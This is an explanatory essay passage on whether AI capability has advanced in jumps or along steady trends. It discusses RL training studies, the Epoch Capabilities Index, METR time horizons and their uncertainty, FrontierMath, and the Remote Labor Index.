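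The same study shows how valuable speed can be. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, the earlier ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time on its first attempt and the original model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL succeeded 28% of the time on its first attempt and the original model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL's success rate was 30% and the original model's was 40%.

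In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed tasks that the original model had almost no chance of solving. They invented a small programming language based on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. A typical puzzle is to write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL did not improve the model, because no attempt earned a reward.

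Sun and colleagues first rewarded programs for each test case they passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Success then rose suddenly to nearly 100% on puzzles the model had not trained on. With tens of thousands of attempts, the original model might have solved a few puzzles, but not nearly all of them. However, the training puzzles came from the same narrow family as the test puzzles, and on other tasks, new skills transferred poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

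In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on an artificial task, so they could see exactly what RL added. The model had to shorten a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It had room for only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. Before RL, the model solved none of 32 problems from the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance turning "bae" directly into "a", which its first training had never shown as one step.

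These shortcuts are new skills, but they work by saving steps, which can make a task possible under a fixed token limit. A longer limit might have let the original model solve some of the same problems slowly. It probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the original model solved only 62.5% of problems in 1,024 attempts even on the easiest level, where the ordinary steps fit within the limit.

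What a model already knows also limits what RL can teach it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning levelled off during RL, while a model that had learned both learned to choose the right one for each problem. The training in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised even the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, but it used a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

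Yue and colleagues' result therefore holds for many ordinary RL runs on small open models, but it is not a limit on RL itself. It is less clear whether the result applies to o3, because OpenAI used far more RL than most of these experiments did, and outsiders can't give o3's base model a thousand attempts to see whether it could solve the same problems.

### When extra time is enough

Extra time helps a weaker model most when it already succeeds occasionally and a quick, reliable check can find the successes. Many programming tasks meet both conditions. Bar exam essays and treatment plans rarely do, because judging an answer takes much of the same expertise as writing it. The larger model may also be cheaper for a company that needs millions of answers, even where the smaller one could eventually match it.

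No amount of time makes up for missing information. Liu (2026) proves a simple version of this in *LLM Capability Limits*. Suppose two patients have identical notes but different diseases, and a model has to say which disease each one has. However long it thinks, it can't tell them apart from the notes, so on average it will be right at most half the time. A blood test could distinguish them immediately. Similarly, a model that never learned an obscure legal rule usually can't deduce it. Giving it a search engine, or replacing it with a larger model that had learned the rule, would help more than another hour of reasoning.

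A model also has to be able to use the extra time, and RL taught reasoning models to do this. Vinge allowed for something similar when he said that the result might be different if a dog's mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up. Even a model trained this way can get diminishing returns from more time, as o3-preview did on the ARC puzzles.

A weaker model falls furthest behind on long tasks, unless something checks the work along the way. When Codex was tested on chains of text operations, each extra step at least halved its success rate. If the rate halves with each step, a task with ten more steps takes about a thousand times as many attempts, and one with twenty more takes about a million times as many. This is one reason researchers now measure how long a task models can complete.

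## Has AI progress as a whole moved in jumps or along a trend?

A bar exam or a set of programming problems is only useful for comparing models within a limited range of ability, because weak models all fail it and strong ones all pass. To follow the best models over several years, researchers need measures that cover a wider range. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Both show fairly steady growth that sped up around 2024. It is harder to say whether growth sped up again in 2026.

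### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks. Not every model has been tested on all of them, so Epoch can't simply average the scores. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Models tested on several benchmarks allow Epoch to compare how hard those benchmarks are. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a good score on it should count for more.

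For each benchmark, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index. D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply scores rise on it. These invented benchmarks show what the formula implies:

| Model's capability (C) | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark (D = 130, a = 0.1) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
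| Hard benchmark (D = 150, a = 0.1) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Hard, steep benchmark (D = 150, a = 0.3) | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Raising capability from 140 to 150 adds 45 points on the steep benchmark and 15 on the easy one. Someone who watched only the steep benchmark would report a breakthrough between 140 and 160, although capability rose by the same amount from each column to the next.

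The numbers on the scale have no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, which came out about 14 months later, at 150. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, the method uses no information about dates or compute, so it doesn't force the scores onto a trend. But the choice of curve does determine what counts as an equal step.

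In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best score over time. The lines fit best when they joined at April 2024, with the score rising about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the faster pace had lasted. Epoch AI warns that its method assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be gradual, so the exact date is uncertain. April 2024 is five months before the preview of o1, and a speed-up spread over a year or more could produce the same join.

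Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra about two months before. At 14 points a year, scores would rise a little over 2 points in two months, so the new record is 2 or 3 points higher than expected from GPT-6 Astra's score.

That is within the scatter around the trend line. Jaeho Lee had earlier given GPT-6 Astra's score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The difference is probably due to Epoch AI refitting the index as results come in, and this 3-point revision is as large as the model's distance above the line. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later, so the new level looks real. But several more models would have to score above the line to show that the slope had changed.

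### How long a task a model can complete

METR's measure has a more natural unit. It gives people and models the same tasks, 228 of them in the version from January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the time that skilled people need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model makes six attempts at every task, after which METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

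chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

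| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

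The horizon grew about 800-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to o3. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

For models up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. The growth rate depends on the period measured. In METR's January 2026 update, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold), and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

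The two measures agree quite well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on Epoch AI's index corresponds to one doubling of the horizon (at 80% success). By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 230 days when the index rises 8 points a year, and about every 130 days when it rises 14. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

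### Small gains in reliability

Exponential growth in task length doesn't require exponential growth in anything inside the model. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is p^n, the same arithmetic that makes exact-match scores jump. Setting it to one half gives

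n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success per step | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed with 50% reliability | 69 | 138 | 693 |
| Steps completed with 80% reliability | 22 | 45 | 223 |
| Steps completed with 99% reliability | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete, so a series of models that halved this rate every seven months would also double its task length every seven months, without a jump. By the last column, success per step has risen by less than one percentage point, and the tasks have become ten times as long.

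Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They also tested whether success per step stays constant by giving models a simple, repetitive task, along with the plan and all the necessary facts. The success rate per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. On real tasks, a model that checks its own work, as o3 does, can also do better than the formula predicts.

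METR's data depart further from what reliability per step would predict. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes under the original set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 could do some tasks of that length and not others, so reliability per step can't be the whole explanation. Some of the growth in horizons must come from models learning to do kinds of tasks that they used to fail every time.

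### How noisy the horizons are

The newest figures are based on very few long tasks. METR's January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Changing the set of tasks also changed the results for old models, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by more than older ones'. The correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

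The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Timothy Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out about ten months after o3. If its horizon was 12 hours, the doubling time between the two models was roughly 115 days. If its horizon was at the bottom of the interval, the doubling time was roughly 210 days, slightly slower than the trend since 2019.

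The doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and includes people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is expected for an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

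METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the task's length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1 reached 40 minutes seven months later. Most of that increase falls within the range where difficulty hardly changes, so it probably exaggerates how much reasoning training improved the model.

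Even people who know the measure well have trouble extrapolating it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within a few weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought the forecast was much too low, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

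### What the public sees, and when

The timing of companies' model releases can alone make steady progress look like jumps. Suppose a company's best model gains 14 index points a year. The public sees steps of about 2 points if the company releases a version every two months, but a jump of more than 10 if it waits nine months.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before the company released ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. So the short gap between GPT-3.5's failure on the bar exam and GPT-4's pass mostly reflects when OpenAI chose to publish. A company can also release several months of work at once, or keep its strongest model for its own staff.

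Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, where they got a rare look at unreleased models. Their report uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

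Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 suggest that the trend in AI progress has become steeper. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after it, but the unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. Mythos was a new family of models, larger than Opus, which would be an ordinary reason for a jump. With so few models, the data can't distinguish a steeper line from a step followed by a slightly less steep line.

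The cause and extent of the acceleration are also in doubt. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain much of it, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

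Epoch AI's figures for the best public models showed no such doubling by September 2026. Epoch estimated the slope at about 15 points a year in December 2025 and about 14 nine months later. That is consistent with a company catching up, but also with an acceleration in models the public hadn't seen.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest recent candidate for a jump. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems, many of which would take a mathematician hours or days, with answers that a program can check. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25%, when no other model had scored above 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and it scored about 10%.

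In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best score rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% later that year. Models that outsiders could test therefore took most of a year to make the jump that OpenAI had announced in one day.

Scores then rose much faster between November 2025 and June 2026. On the hardest group of problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Most of the rise came between the first two models, and scores do rise steeply when a benchmark's problems are of similar difficulty.

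By the autumn, models were solving problems that no one had solved before. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

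This was more than doing old work faster, since mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. But it doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped. An open problem counts as solved only when the solution is complete, so steady improvement could have led to the same result. OpenAI had also given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model solved 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate fits the early part of an S-shaped curve, and the results made such an impression because OpenAI published all the successes at once. There were earlier signs too, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic had each solved a longstanding problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by the time Fable 5 set its FrontierMath record.

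### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Two slightly earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 21%, so there was an intermediate stage. But the score rose by about 18 points in eleven months and then by 20 in about two, which is about six times as many points per month.

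The odds of success give a fairer comparison, because percentages follow an S-shaped curve and move slowly near zero even when a model is improving steadily. The odds were 1 to 39 at the start and about 1 to 4 with GPT-6 Astra, a tenfold improvement. At the same monthly rate, they would have improved by another factor of 1.5 over the next two months, giving a score of about 29%. Fable 5.2 scored 12 points higher, so the S-shaped curve explains a large part of the apparent leap but not all of it.

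The remaining gain may not come from the model alone. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, and its launch result may not use the same setup as the benchmark's first results. The gain is still one of the better candidates for a real jump in 2026, and a more interesting one than the score of 174 on Epoch AI's index.

### What an average hides

A single index can rise smoothly while the abilities it measures improve at different rates. When GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166, it scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher on software engineering.

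The index can also miss differences that matter to an employer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on it, but when Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work, Astra scored 17 points lower. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended ones. That fits how reinforcement learning works, since it depends on scoring results, and open-ended work such as choosing a research direction is hard to score. If they are right, a trend based on verifiable tasks will overstate progress on open-ended ones.

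Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar complaint about the time horizon, which is measured on tasks that are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes, unlike most jobs. METR acknowledges these limits, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, judging each test design only as useful or not can hide steady improvement.

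Naam has the best evidence that performance on real work lags behind the benchmarks. He estimates from internal company figures that models reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Predictions based on Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the project might finish the same work in a tenth of the time.

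The length of a task also seems to matter less in real work. If failures came from independent mistakes, a model that succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks would succeed on 50% of tasks that take about 50 minutes. But OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Many of the failures on short tasks must have other causes, such as an unclear request or missing background, and making a model more reliable at each step won't necessarily fix those. The increase since March shows that agents are getting better at messy work too. It may understate their improvement if researchers assign harder tasks as they come to trust the models.
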